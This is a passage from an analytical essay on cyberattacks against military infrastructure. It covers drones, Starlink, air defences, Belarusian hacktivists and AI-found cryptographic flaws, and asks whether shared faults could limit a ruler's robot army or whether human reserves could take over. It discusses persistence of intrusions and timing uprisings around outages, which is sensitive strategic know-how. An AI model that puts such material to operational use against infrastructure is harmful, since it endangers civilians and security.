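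The Bundeswehr nevertheless grounded all its Quantum Systems drones, and the company missed a military exercise. The company had discovered the attack in late October and said by 13 November that the fleet was ready to fly, so the grounding probably lasted two or three weeks at most. Anadolu Agency's *Alman İHA üreticisi Quantum Systems'e siber saldırı* (2026) reports a statement in which the company blamed hostile actors. Investigators have not publicly identified them. A senior German prosecutor has taken up the case, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Generalstaatsanwalt ermittelt nach Cyberattacke auf Quantum* (2026).

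The owner grounded the whole fleet because it no longer trusted the software that the drones shared, even though the malicious program never ran on a drone. In peacetime this was probably the right decision. If there was a 5% chance that the program had reached the drones and would destroy them, and replacing them would take 200 days, then continuing to fly would lose an average of ten days' service, as much as grounding the fleet for ten days.

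In a war, flying drones today may matter far more than flying them next month, so the owner might have to use drones it did not trust. An enemy could also exploit the owner's caution by planting a suspicious file. Even if the file didn't work, its discovery might lead a government to ground its drones on the eve of an invasion.

The German order covered one maker's products, so the Bundeswehr could keep flying drones from other companies. This benefit of diversity requires only that the owner can tell which machines are under suspicion, even if the designs' failures are not strictly independent.

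### Air defences and a blackout

An attacker doesn't need to reach every machine if they all rely on one system. On 22 June 2025, American bombers struck three Iranian nuclear sites in less than half an hour. *US used cyber weapons to disrupt Iranian air defenses during 2025 strikes* (The Record, 2026) cites several unnamed American officials who said that the military's Cyber Command had disrupted a separate military system connected to the sites. They said this helped prevent Iran from launching missiles at the bombers and was easier than breaking into the systems inside the fortified sites. The Americans had looked for what engineers call a single point of failure. One source explained that military systems consist of many components that must all work, so a weakness in any of them can disrupt the whole system.

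The officials claimed only that the cyberattack helped. Israel had been bombing Iran's air defences for nine days, and the bombers were B-2s, which are designed to be hard for radar to detect. Even without the cyberattack, Iran might have launched few missiles or none. The officials did not say how much of the air-defence network stopped working or for how long, but an outage of less than an hour may have been enough.

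American leaders hinted at something similar after the raid on Caracas on 3 January 2026, in which special forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. President Trump credited "a certain expertise" with turning off most of the city's lights. Officials said that Cyber Command had cut the power and also disrupted air-defence radar and handheld radios. According to Latin Times, which summarises a New York Times report, planners timed the blackout to help aircraft approach undetected. In *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026), former officials and security experts also told Axios that a military cyber operation was likely.

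However, someone had also physically damaged electrical equipment. CyberScoop describes pictures from two Caracas substations that appear to show bullet marks, destroyed machinery and leaking oil. Airwars (2026), which records civilian harm from military action, quotes Venezuela's state power company as saying that the attack severely damaged both substations and put several power lines out of service. Brumfield, in *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan*, counts at least three damaged substations and reports experts' opinion that this damage alone could explain the outages. SecurityWeek mentions another possibility, a graphite bomb, which short-circuits electrical equipment. None of this rules out a cyberattack as well, but it means the blackout does not prove there was one.

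Louise Marie Hurel of the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, warns in the institute's *Layered Ambiguity* that outsiders can only speculate about what Cyber Command contributed. Venezuela's grid had been failing for years, and a single hydroelectric dam supplied roughly 70% to 80% of the country's electricity. When most of the country lost power in 2019, Maduro blamed an American cyberattack, but most experts blamed decay and a fire that had destroyed the lines from the dam. Sabotage is hard to distinguish from an ordinary breakdown in a grid like this. Hurel adds that the state of Venezuela's air defences was also uncertain, so disabling them may have been easier than reports suggest.

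Even if hackers did cause the blackout, Hurel does not think it explains the raid's success. The helicopters needed the air defences disabled, and jamming or bombs could do that whether or not the city had power. A blackout makes a force's work harder, but soldiers with batteries and generators can still fight.

### The first hours of the 2026 war with Iran

The largest operation, and the one with the boldest official claim, began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. General Dan Caine, America's most senior officer, said that space and cyber operations had left Iran "without the ability to see, coordinate or respond effectively", according to Defense One's *Cyber, Space Commands were among 'first movers' in strikes on Iran* (2026). RUSI's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty* reports that Iran nevertheless struck back at American bases in Bahrain, Qatar,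 Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates. Caine's word "effectively" allows for some retaliation, but a force that can attack bases in four countries has not failed as a whole. Some of its units could evidently keep operating with damaged networks.

The cyber effects described in most detail were narrow. *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran* (Uren, 2026) draws on Financial Times reporting about the strike that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, at the start of the war. Israel had access to nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras and used them, along with hacked mobile networks, to confirm that Khamenei was meeting senior officials as planned. A cyber operation also disrupted mobile phones near the compound so that the guards could not receive a warning, and this disruption had to last only until the bombs arrived.

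Israel had spent years building the intelligence system behind this strike. Sources told the Financial Times that the cameras and phone data became less useful once the war began, because people under attack abandon their routines and go to shelters. About four hours after the first strikes, the Iranian government cut off the country's internet. Uren suggests that a more successful cyber campaign is more likely to drive its victim to such drastic steps, which limits how long the campaign remains useful.

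This inference rests on one case, and Uren notes that Iran's rulers routinely shut down the internet in response to domestic unrest. Four hours is also the time until the shutdown, not how long every intrusion lasted. Caine claimed that American cyber and space operations continued throughout the first 57 hours. Still, the Israeli sources and the shutdown suggest that surprise helped a great deal but did not last. Hurel describes a similar pattern in Ukraine and Venezuela, where cyber effects seemed to matter most at the beginning.

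The long preparation constrains attackers. An enemy that needs a year to break into a robot force cannot use a cyberattack against it in a crisis that begins next week, unless it has already done the work. A large attack may also reveal the intruders' access, causing them to lose a source of intelligence that might have been more valuable than the attack.

But an attacker who already knows the target does not always need years to prepare. At Viasat, the intruders entered a management centre in Turin on the evening before the invasion and were sending destructive commands by the next morning. Colaluca said they had understood the network deeply in some respects, so they had probably studied it in advance. Apart from the German case, all these operations began before April 2026, when Carlini and colleagues reported that an AI model could write working exploits in large numbers. The earlier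 operations may therefore be a poor guide to how long an attacker would need now.

### Why attackers rarely turn weapons on their owners

In none of these cases did a weapon fire on its own side at an attacker's command. Apart from Viasat's captured modems, the nearest thing to subversion was in Iran, where Israel used the government's own traffic cameras to help kill the country's leader. After the bombing started, a popular Iranian prayer app also sent its users messages, including one that told soldiers to lay down their weapons or join "the forces of liberation". Like a plotter's radio broadcast, it reached many people at once, but there is no evidence that any soldier obeyed.

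One reason is that stopping a machine is much easier than steering it. Suppose a missile battery depends on ten components, and an attacker has a 20% chance of compromising each of them, independently of the others. Breaking any one stops the battery, so the chance of disabling it is

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%

If turning the battery on its owner required control of three particular components, the chance would be 0.2^3, or 0.8%. If it required all ten, the chance would be about one in ten million. A real attacker who has compromised one component can often move on to the next, so the difference is usually smaller, but an attack that requires all ten is still less likely to succeed.

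Human operators also make a force harder to subvert. Most weapons today need a person to approve the target, and an operator whose drone began to turn towards friendly troops would try to stop it. An AI-directed force would remove many of these people, so the lack of past cases is weak evidence that such a force would be hard to subvert.

Attackers may have had little use for subversion. A state about to bomb its enemy has its own weapons and only needs the enemy's to stop working for an hour. A spy agency that controls a city's cameras learns more by watching quietly than by tampering with them. Taking over an army's weapons would most benefit people who have no army, such as a small group planning a coup.

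Some subversions are also likely to stay secret. Thousands of customers notice when their modems die, but a missile that hits the wrong target may look like an accident, and both the attacker and the victim may prefer not to correct that impression. The public record therefore probably understates how common subversion is, by an unknown amount.

In a few well-known cases, attackers did turn equipment against its owners. Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, made centrifuges at Iran's uranium plant in Natanz damage themselves while the operators saw normal readings. It may have destroyed about 1,000 of some 9,000 machines over several months. Misleading individual drones with false GPS signals is now routine in Ukraine, which is why the "1001" software guards against them. Dozens of Russian attack drones have strayed into Belarus, probably because Ukraine had misled their navigation.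 False signals affect only drones within range of a transmitter, and usually send them off course rather than back at the people who launched them.

The closest precedent for a whole fleet attacking its owners occurred in Lebanon on 17 September 2024, when thousands of pagers that the armed group Hezbollah had given its members exploded at about the same time. The pagers, and radios that exploded the next day, killed dozens of people and wounded about 3,000, including bystanders and children. Israel had hidden explosives in the devices before Hezbollah bought them. It then exploited the confusion, killing Hezbollah's leader and sending troops into southern Lebanon within about two weeks.

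No hacker could have made ordinary pagers explode like this, and the operation took years of work by people who built and sold the devices. Armed robots would already carry weapons, so an attacker would only have to gain control of them, without adding explosives.

### How much of a force has one attack stopped?

The table compares the six main cases, using official claims where nothing better exists.

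| Case | What failed | For how long | Who took advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viasat, February 2022 | most active KA-SAT modems in Ukraine, and many elsewhere | hours to days for the network, weeks for many modems | Russia invaded that day, but the military benefit is disputed |
| Iran, June 2025 | an undisclosed part of the air defences | undisclosed, but the strike took under half an hour | American bombers |
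| "1001" software, July 2025 | the system for converting more drones | unknown | nobody, as far as is known |
| Caracas, January 2026 | power in parts of the city, and perhaps radar and radios | varied by district | the American raiders |
| Iran, from February 2026 | phones near one compound, and an unknown share of military networks | hours for the best-described effects | American and Israeli forces |
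| Quantum Systems, autumn 2026 | one maker's drones in German service, on their owner's orders | two or three weeks at most | nobody |

No army stopped operating in any of these cases. When a failure affected most equipment of one kind, as with the modems in Ukraine and the drones in Germany, the army had other kinds to use. The attacks that seem to have worked, in Iran and perhaps in Caracas, each opened a short gap for aircraft already on their way, and other weapons had weakened the target or could have opened the same gap.

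The targets in Iran and Venezuela were also weaker than a major power would be. Erica Lonergan of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, called both operations ideal uses of cyber capabilities but told The Record that she would not generalise from them to a conflict with China. Failed attacks also get less attention than successful ones. Ukraine said in 2022 that it had stopped Russian hackers while they were still preparing to steal information from Delta, its battlefield software, and attempts against it have continued.

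These cases therefore support only a limited version of the idea that one attack can bring down a whole force. An attacker can disable a shared component across an entire country on a chosen day, and can exploit the disruption if troops or aircraft are ready. But the cases could hardly have shown a whole army failing, because no army yet depends on one model, one network or one update chain for everything it does.

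The cyberattack on Viasat is the best guide to what might happen to a homogeneous robot force with a single management system. Within about two hours, most of the Ukrainian modems under one management system had gone offline, while customers whom Viasat managed separately kept their service. The robot force would have no separately managed units that could keep operating.

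## Human and analog fallback

When a homogeneous force fails, its owner needs something outside it that can take over. This fallback can be people, equipment or procedures, and it can be much cruder than what it replaces. The 911 staff who kept taking calls after CrowdStrike's bad update were one example. The Navy's drone boats had no fallback when Starlink failed.

A fallback must not depend on whatever has failed. Reserve police officers are little help if the government can call them up only over the network that has gone down.

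The human fallback force must also be large enough to cover the robots' posts. Suppose 1,000 robots each guard one post around the clock. A week has 168 hours, so if people work 40 of them, each post needs 4.2 people and all the posts together need 4,200. On 12-hour shifts with no days off, 2,000 people could cover the posts for a short emergency. A government would save little by buying robots if it also kept 4,200 people ready, so it would probably keep far fewer and plan to leave many posts empty.

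The people who take over must have practised working without the machines, or they will be learning during the emergency. They must also start in time. American bombers needed less than half an hour over Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, so a reserve that takes a day to assemble would have been useless against them. Such a reserve might do well against a revolt like Iraq's in 1991, which took six days to spread from Basra to Karbala.

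### One night without Starlink

Ukrainian soldiers use Starlink to talk to headquarters, share drone video and control some of the drones. At 10:41 p.m. on 24 July 2025, Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, wrote that Starlink was down along the entire front. *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications* (Hunder) traces the outage to a software failure inside the network. Service returned between about 12:35 and 1:05 a.m., according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Starlink back online overnight* (2025).

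Brovdi said that crews had flown combat missions without a video feed and had used strike drones for reconnaissance. Polskie Radio's *Ukraine says Starlink outage crippled frontline comms for 2.5 hours* (2025) adds that drone units delayed some missions. But Oleksandr Dmitriev, whose OCHI system gathers video from thousands of drone crews, told Hunder that without the internet the ability to fight is "practically gone", and he wanted local links that work without it.

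The Starlink outage was an easy test of the fallback. It lasted two and a half hours and probably hit both armies, because Russian troops were using smuggled terminals, so neither side was well placed to exploit it. Starlink failed along the front again that September for about half an hour, according to The Insider's *Starlink outage along front lines disrupts Ukrainian military operations*.

### Cut off for good

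In February 2026 only the Russians lost Starlink. SpaceX first blocked terminals moving faster than about 90 kilometres an hour, to stop Russia from mounting them on drones. It then blocked every terminal in Ukraine that the government in Kyiv had not registered. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) dates the cut-off to 1 February, while *Russians cut off from the Starlink system. Day 1448 of the war*, from the Warsaw research centre OSW, dates it to 5 February. The two dates probably refer to different steps.

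Russian commanders lost much of their view of the battlefield. The Insider's *No connection* quotes one Russian war correspondent as saying that most command posts had no drone video, and another as saying that control over parts of the front had returned to its 2022 level. Units with no second link nearby lost contact altogether, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian brigades detail Starlink crackdown*.

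The loss of Starlink affected Russia's long-range drones most. In January, the service had let cheap drones hit vehicles up to 100 kilometres behind the front. In the weeks after the cut-off, The Insider found no new videos of such strikes from Rubikon, the Russian drone unit that had been publishing them.

Troops went back to radios, field telephones and cable, which carried messages but less safely. In The Kyiv Independent's *'Don't believe in fairy tales'*, a Ukrainian officer says that Russian drone pilots now had to pass on information by radio, where he could intercept it. Other units set up chains of Wi-Fi relays, and Ukrainian drones reportedly attacked the soldiers who climbed up to install the antennas.

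Some of the substitutes had dependencies of their own. Soldiers who tried dishes for Russia's Yamal satellites complained that they needed the internet to look up the code for aiming the dish. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, one American company, Ubiquiti, made roughly 80% of the radio-bridge hardware that researchers found at Russian positions. Russia's own censor made things worse on 10 February by slowing Telegram, a messaging app the troops relied on, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

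Russian soldiers desperate to get Starlink back were also easy to fool. Ukrainian hackers offered them a fake registration service and collected the locations of nearly 2,500 terminals and almost $6,000 in fees.

On 5 February Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, called the Russians' situation under the Starlink restrictions a "disaster", according to The War Zone's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk’s Starlink Restrictions*. Four days later he said that they had begun mass deliveries of their own satellite terminals. On 17 February Ukraine's military intelligence said that Russia's alternatives to Starlink had not worked, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russian forces’ Starlink alternative fails* (2026).

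Forecasts of a full recovery varied just as much. *1 Month In, How Has Starlink Shutdown Impacted Russia's War Effort?* (Kitachayev, 2026) cites a Ukrainian analyst's estimate that Russia would need about three months, possibly longer, to spread a technical solution through its army. The Institute for the Study of War expected Russia to need at least half a year to recreate some of the lost drone strikes, and the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, expected no adequate replacement for three to five years. These forecasts mostly concern different capabilities, and sending a text message takes much less equipment than steering a drone by live video.

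Russia's own satellite network, Rassvet, still gave only intermittent connections in August, with 292 satellites planned by the end of 2027 (Advanced Television, *Russia's Starlink rival looks to 2027 access*, 2026). By November, Russia was using it for military communications over Ukraine, according to Ukrainian intelligence officials (cited in Flynn, *Russia using own version of Starlink for military comms over Ukraine*, 2026).

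The effect on the fighting is harder to judge. Ukraine counted 338 clashes on 1 February and no more than 200 on any day of the following week. But the average for January and February was about 180, so the drop owes more to an unusually busy 1 February than to the Starlink shutdown. Ukraine then retook more than 200 square kilometres in less than a week by one count, or 49 by a more cautious one. NATO officials credited the shutdown, though Ukraine had also moved large forces to the area. Elsewhere the Russians were still advancing, and OSW reported that they captured the town of Shakhove after months of fighting.

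The Kyiv Independent argues that Russia's scattered infantry assaults barely need Starlink. Russia also had a large advantage in drones that pilots steer through a fibre-optic cable, which no satellite company can switch off. According to *What happened after Elon Musk took the Russian army offline*, Russian shelling had increased again by mid-February, mostly against positions the gunners had mapped long before.

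The Russian army survived the loss because it still had many people who could shoot, dig in and pass on orders without a satellite. Robots that needed the link for their orders would have stopped on the first day, and robots built to work without it would have kept following their last orders, whether or not those still made sense.

### Iran's orders in advance

An army can prepare for losing its network by deciding beforehand what each unit will do alone. Iran's Revolutionary Guards, who protect the regime and are separate from the regular army, adopted this approach after watching Iraq's army collapse in 2003. The Soufan Center's *Iran's 'Mosaic Defense' Strategy* (2026) describes 31 regional commands, each with its own intelligence, weapons stocks and chain of command. Reuters reported that commanders had also named successors spanning three ranks before the American and Israeli attack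 of 28 February 2026. Abbas Araghchi, the foreign minister, said that units were acting on general instructions given in advance.

Iran's Revolutionary Guards kept firing after an attack killed the country's leader and several top commanders, and after American cyber operations disrupted the Guards' communications. Robert Tollast suggests in RUSI's *Military briefing* (2026) that missile crews may have used field telephones, messengers or a military fibre-optic line. He adds that local commanders who know what to do without orders still need some command infrastructure.

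Letting units act alone made coordination harder. By mid-March Iranian units were firing "at will", and the Institute for the Study of War's *The War in Iran* (2026) judged that the Guards almost certainly could not run a centrally directed campaign, such as one that saved the best missiles for later. Launches were falling, partly because Israel had knocked out more than half of the launchers. Shuker and Milburn's *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed* (2026) reports that Iran ended the war with roughly 100 working launchers out of about 480, yet that the regime survived and negotiated from a stronger position than before. It attributes this partly to decentralised command, along with Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz and an economy built to withstand sanctions.

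Units acting alone may also hit the wrong target. Araghchi said that units the government could not reach were responsible for strikes on Oman. This may be true, but a government that had ordered the strikes would have had good reason to say the same. Middle East Forum's *Tehran Apologizes for Gulf Arab Strikes as Missile Capability Crumbles*, from an American advocacy group, questions whether Iranian units were out of control at the start. It notes that Iran fired 137 missiles and 209 drones at the United Arab Emirates on the first day, which looks like a plan. But isolated units can still carry out an existing plan, even if they can't easily receive a new one. According to Modern Diplomacy's *No One Behind the Wheel* (2026), Michael Connell, an expert on Iran's armed forces, had warned that this kind of decentralisation could lead to unintended escalation.

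The owner of a robot force could also load general instructions into every robot. This would help if the network failed, but not if the robots themselves were faulty. And 31 human commanders will interpret a vague instruction in different ways, while robots running the same model might all misread it and fire on the same neutral country.

### Old tools and rusty skills

Some reserves avoid computers altogether. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, argued for them in *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit*, a 2014 paper for the Center for a New American Security. Danzig wrote that digital systems benefit a country but also make it less secure. He advised removing nonessential features from critical systems and adding safeguards that a hacker cannot reach through a network. People could approve important steps, analog devices could check digital ones, and operators could keep a way of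 doing the job without a computer.

A pressure valve held shut by a spring opens at its set pressure whatever the control software reports. The physical button on the drone boats that blocks accidental commands works on the same principle. Devices like these can stop a machine from doing harm, but they can't take over its work, such as patrolling a street.

Celestial navigation, or finding a position from the stars, can replace GPS, though only roughly. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching it to officers in 2015, largely because an enemy might jam or hack GPS. A trained navigator with a sextant, an almanac and an accurate clock can usually fix a ship's position to within a mile or two, which is accurate enough to cross an ocean but not to aim a missile. Luckily for the Navy, the skill had survived in places such as the US Merchant Marine Academy, which had never stopped teaching it.

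Unused skills fade quickly. Winfred Arthur and colleagues pooled dozens of studies in 1998 and found that after more than a year without practice, people scored about 1.4 standard deviations lower than at the end of training. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person would do worse than about 92% of people who had just finished the course. Physical skills lasted better than mental ones.

Stephen Casner and colleagues found a similar split in 2014, when they tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still fly by hand fairly well, but they had much more trouble keeping track of where they were and working out what to do next without the computer.

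Automation can also weaken skills that people are still using. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help spot growths during colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients. Afterward, when they worked without the AI, that rate was 22.4%. The two periods involved different patients, so the AI may not explain the whole drop.

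None of these studies concerned soldiers. But if the pattern holds, reservists would remember how to shoot for longer than how to run a battle by map and radio, the skill they would need most if the network failed. The obvious remedy is to switch the machines off regularly and let people practise. A dictator might object to this, because human officers would be rehearsing how to take control of the capital while the robots are off.

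### The ruler's dilemma

An elected government that keeps a human reserve mainly has to worry about the cost. A ruler who automated the army to stop depending on people has a worse problem, because a reserve strong enough to save the regime is also strong enough to refuse its orders or overthrow it.

If, for example, holding the country without robots takes 40,000 people and seizing the capital takes 3,000, any reserve large enough to replace the robots is also large enough to seize the capital. The robots can keep the reserve in check while they work, but the ruler will need the reserve only when the robots fail. Its officers will know this and could demand a share of power before they agree to help. Any who understood the robots' weaknesses could also cause the failure themselves.

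Iran's Revolutionary Guards show how a force that rescues a government can gain power over it, although they are not a reserve for a robot army. Hafezi and McDowall (2026) report in *Iran's new leader, still silent, was elevated by the Revolutionary Guards* that the Guards forced through the choice of Mojtaba Khamenei, the dead leader's son, and threatened critics of the choice. They were also furious when the president apologised to Gulf states for Iranian attacks, and he had to back down. One senior Iranian source said that the Guards were now running the country.

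However, the Guards were already very powerful before the war, and the new leader may have regained some power. In August, the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report* (2026) judged that a round of military appointments had consolidated his and his inner circle's authority, although the Guards' commander still had an outsized role in decisions.

A human reserve too weak to threaten the ruler may also be too weak to help if the AI forces fail. A few hundred guards could defend a palace but not a dozen cities. Walls, locked gates and wired alarms carry no risk of mutiny and can slow a crowd, but they can't arrest its leaders or retake a province.

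A ruler could treat this as a gamble. Let q be the chance in any year that the robots collapse, and suppose a reserve raises the ruler's chance of surviving a collapse from a to b. Let d be the extra chance each year that the reserve itself brings the ruler down. The reserve makes the ruler safer if

q(b − a) > d

If the robots collapse once in 50 years on average and the reserve raises the ruler's chance of surviving a collapse from 20% to 70%, the reserve has a 1% chance of saving the ruler each year. The ruler should keep the reserve only if it adds less than a 1% chance of overthrow each year. If the robots collapse only once in 500 years, the limit falls to one in 1,000, and few rulers could be confident that an army poses so little risk.

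The more reliable the robots seem, the more tempted the ruler is to disband the reserve. But the ruler would have to guess q, and someone who fears officers more than software will probably guess low.

### Ways out, and their weaknesses

Many rulers would start with a small, well-paid guard that could hold the capital and the robots' depots while engineers repaired the rest of the force, much as the Republican Guard helped Saddam Hussein keep Baghdad in 1991. This might work if the repair took two days, but if it took as long as replacing Viasat's modems, the provinces could be lost before the robots returned. A small guard is also easier to bribe because fewer people have to agree, and a few battalions have been enough for past coups.

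Foreign troops have less hope of ruling the country themselves. But their own government can withdraw them or set conditions, and it may be busy elsewhere when the ruler needs help, as Assad's allies were in 2024.

The ruler could instead divide a large reserve into many local forces, none able to take the capital alone. Iran's 31 provincial commands suggest that such forces can keep working when the centre is under attack. But each force may also start to act like a small government, and a successful revolt in one province could lead the others to join.

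A ruler could also train a large human reserve and lock up its weapons. If the locks are electronic, the ruler has to decide what they do when the computers fail. The reserve will be unarmed when it is needed if they stay shut, but if they open, anyone who can crash the system can arm the reserve. Mechanical locks avoid this problem, but the ruler has to trust whoever holds the keys.

The last resort is a second robot force, which would have no political loyalties of its own. It would have to differ from the first in more than its manufacturer, because separately built systems often share faults. Keeping it switched off and disconnected would protect it from many attacks, but it would miss updates and, when switched on, might have flaws that enemies had known about for years. If both forces obeyed the same ruler, anyone who could forge that ruler's orders could control both.

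## The argument that shared vulnerability limits automated tyranny

Rulers have always had to worry about the people who enforce their rule. In his eighteenth-century essay *Of the First Principles of Government*, Hume asked how a few people so easily govern the many, who are always stronger. He answered that every government rests on opinion. He wrote that a sultan of Egypt or an emperor of Rome might drive unarmed subjects like animals, but had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion".

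Hume used "opinion" mainly to mean the belief that a government is useful and the belief that it has a right to rule. He thought fear mattered less than it seems to. A tyrant can physically overpower only a few people himself, so people fear him because they expect others to obey him. Robots that always obeyed would undermine this reasoning, because they would enforce the ruler's orders whatever anyone believed. The robots' shared faults might limit the ruler instead.

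The argument that they could has five premises:

1. The force depends on shared components.
2. Someone opposed to the ruler can find a fault in them.
3. That person can trigger the fault at a time of their choosing.
4. The outage lasts long enough for people to act.
5. The people who act leave the country freer.

The first four are enough to threaten the ruler. Without the fifth, they offer little hope to anyone else.

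The robots in such a force will plausibly share some component. A ruler can buy them from several makers, but a ruler who wants sole control needs all of them to recognise the same person's orders. Forethought suggests adding a shared component on purpose, a remote off-switch that people control and that doesn't rely on a trained model behaving as intended. A court that held the switch might stop a coup. But a ruler already in power would remove the switch or keep the only key, so the argument has to rely on faults that nobody planned.

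### What hackers did in Belarus

Belarus offers the best evidence on whether a regime's opponents can break into its systems. According to Global Voices (2022), local IT professionals and other citizens set up the Cyber Partisans hacking group in September 2020, during the crackdown that followed Lukashenko's disputed election victory. In *Belarus's New Revolutionaries* (Gallagher, 2022), a member said the group had about 60 people, of whom only about ten did the hacking.

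In 2021 the group said it had taken more than five terabytes of data from the Interior Ministry (Euronews, 2021). Its hacks gave it access to passport records, police personnel files and recordings from the government's own wiretaps. One ministry database, "Street Riots", had registered almost 39,000 people in 2020 alone, according to the hackers' account in DW's *Belarus hackers vow to overthrow regime*. The hackers also obtained 10 million passport and driving-licence photos. ByPol, a group of former police officers, used them to build a face-recognition system that could identify suspected spies and officers filmed attacking protesters.

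Lukashenko told officials who could not protect their computers to "go back to paper", according to Euromaidan Press' *Belarusian cyber-guerillas have a victory plan for the revolution*. A ministry can work on paper, though more slowly, but a robot can't operate without its computer.

In January 2022, as Russian troops arrived in Belarus before the invasion of Ukraine, the Cyber Partisans encrypted files on the state railway's computers. They offered to unlock the files if the Russian troops left and the government freed 50 political prisoners who needed medical care. Ticket systems failed and trains reportedly stopped in several cities. SecurityWeek reports that the hackers had also reached the signalling and control system but left it alone for safety reasons.

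The government met neither demand. A former railway employee told Gallagher that the cyberattacks, together with ByPol's physical sabotage, disrupted Russian military transport for a week in March but did not stop Russia's operations. He estimated that the railway had since repaired 90% of its systems. Gallagher could not confirm either claim.

The attacks have continued. *In the digital shadows, Belarusian cyber partisans unnerve Lukashenka* (Kirichenko, 2025) describes a leak of 40,000 messages sent through the website of the KGB, the Belarusian secret police. The group also says it got into a state fertiliser company's systems, including heating systems with no internet connection. Its most recent large target was Russia's statistics agency. *Russia's statistics agency confirms cyberattack claimed by Belarusian and Ukrainian hackers* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that an allied group claimed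 access to about 25,000 computers and other devices there. The agency confirmed an attack but said it had found no evidence that the hackers had compromised its databases.

So a few dozen volunteers can get into a regime's systems repeatedly, even if they exaggerate some of their successes. But Lukashenko was still president in November 2026. Vasileios Karagiannopoulos, an outside expert at the University of Portsmouth, thinks the Cyber Partisans' main achievement is putting the Belarusian crisis on the international agenda. Their spokesperson, Yuliana Shemetovets, admits in The Record's *How the Belarusian Cyber Partisans are fighting a digital war* that their capacity for a real revolution is limited.

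One reason is that the police did not need the databases to beat people. Similar access might have stopped robot police, so an automated regime would be a better target for hackers, but they would also have fewer allies inside it. Aliaksandr Azarau, a police lieutenant colonel, joined ByPol after hearing commanders give what he considered illegal orders to attack peaceful protesters. ByPol's members then helped the hackers interpret the stolen files. Robots given the same orders would not defect and provide that help.

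### Who learns of a weakness first

AI has made faults easier to find, but a few companies own the strongest models for finding them. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

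*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the companies and the government coordinated their statements after a week of confusing warnings. They named no algorithms, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer American standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, do not share the weaknesses.

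Robots that check digital signatures on their orders rely on cryptography too, though the companies have not said whether their findings affect signatures. The case suggests that the company that owned the model would be the first to learn of a way to forge a ruler's orders, followed by the government it reported to. If that government were the tyranny, it could replace the faulty method in its own robots before its opponents knew about the fault. If the tyranny were abroad, the government holding the secret could use it to stop the robots, but it might prefer to go on secretly reading the tyrant's messages.

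Anthropic had been more open about less dangerous discoveries. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. Publishing harmless findings and withholding dangerous ones is sensible, but it means that a weakness that could stop a whole robot army would be among the last that dissidents heard about.

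Companies may also restrict the tools to users they trust, and dissidents in a police state would have trouble qualifying. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber capability and that it would at first limit the strongest capabilities to trusted testers.

On the other side, more than 100 companies warned in August 2026 that AI was making sophisticated hacking cheaper and more accessible, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The joint statement notes that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research. A dissident with a year-old AI model might well find a flaw that the ruler's engineers never looked for.

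But if the engineers had searched with a better model than the dissident's, the remaining flaws would be the ones it had missed, and a weaker model would probably miss most of them too. The dissident's best hopes would be a careless owner, an insider or a friendly foreign government. Carelessness is not rare. Shemetovets says the Belarusian regime has improved its security only slightly since the attacks began, because it lacks skilled people.

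### Choosing the day

Opponents who break into a system must keep their access until the right moment to use it. The Cyber Partisans sometimes leave what Shemetovets calls "cyber bombs" in a network, to set off later. More often they stay hidden and maintain their access, which takes constant work. She told The Record that the group could lose some of its access if it took a week off. Antoniuk (2026), in *Belarusian hacktivists admit to 2023 breach of Russian state healthcare network*, reports that the group abandoned its access to Moscow's health department because the network was not a priority.

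Suppose the owner of a robot force has a 2% chance each week of finding and closing any one way in. The chance that it stays open for a year is

0.98^52 ≈ 35%

If the hackers have three independent ways in, the chance that at least one still works after a year is about 72%. They therefore need either several ways in or an uprising that comes soon. Uprisings are hard to predict, and in early 1916 nobody in Petrograd could have known that a revolution would begin the following February.

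In April 2021 the Cyber Partisans published a plan for "Moment X", when mass protests and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure would begin together, on a date the group hoped to choose. Protesters would have an app for paralysing state websites and a map of the regime's vulnerabilities, while self-defence squads guarded the streets. A waiting period of secret length would come first, to tire the regime and make it less vigilant. More than five years later, Moment X has not happened. In an article on the plan, Euromaidan Press judged that the main threat to it was inactivity among citizens, many of whom were exhausted or leaving the country, rather than the security forces.

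Any such plan requires thousands of people to know when to act without the ruler knowing too. An outage could get around this by serving as the signal. If every robot in the capital froze at noon, people would see it and know that everyone else could see it too, much as coup plotters hope a radio broadcast will reach every officer at once.

But a ruler could also fake an outage by freezing the robots for an hour to see who came into the streets. People who suspected a trap would wait, and a real outage might end before enough of them had changed their minds.

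### Repairing machines and gathering people

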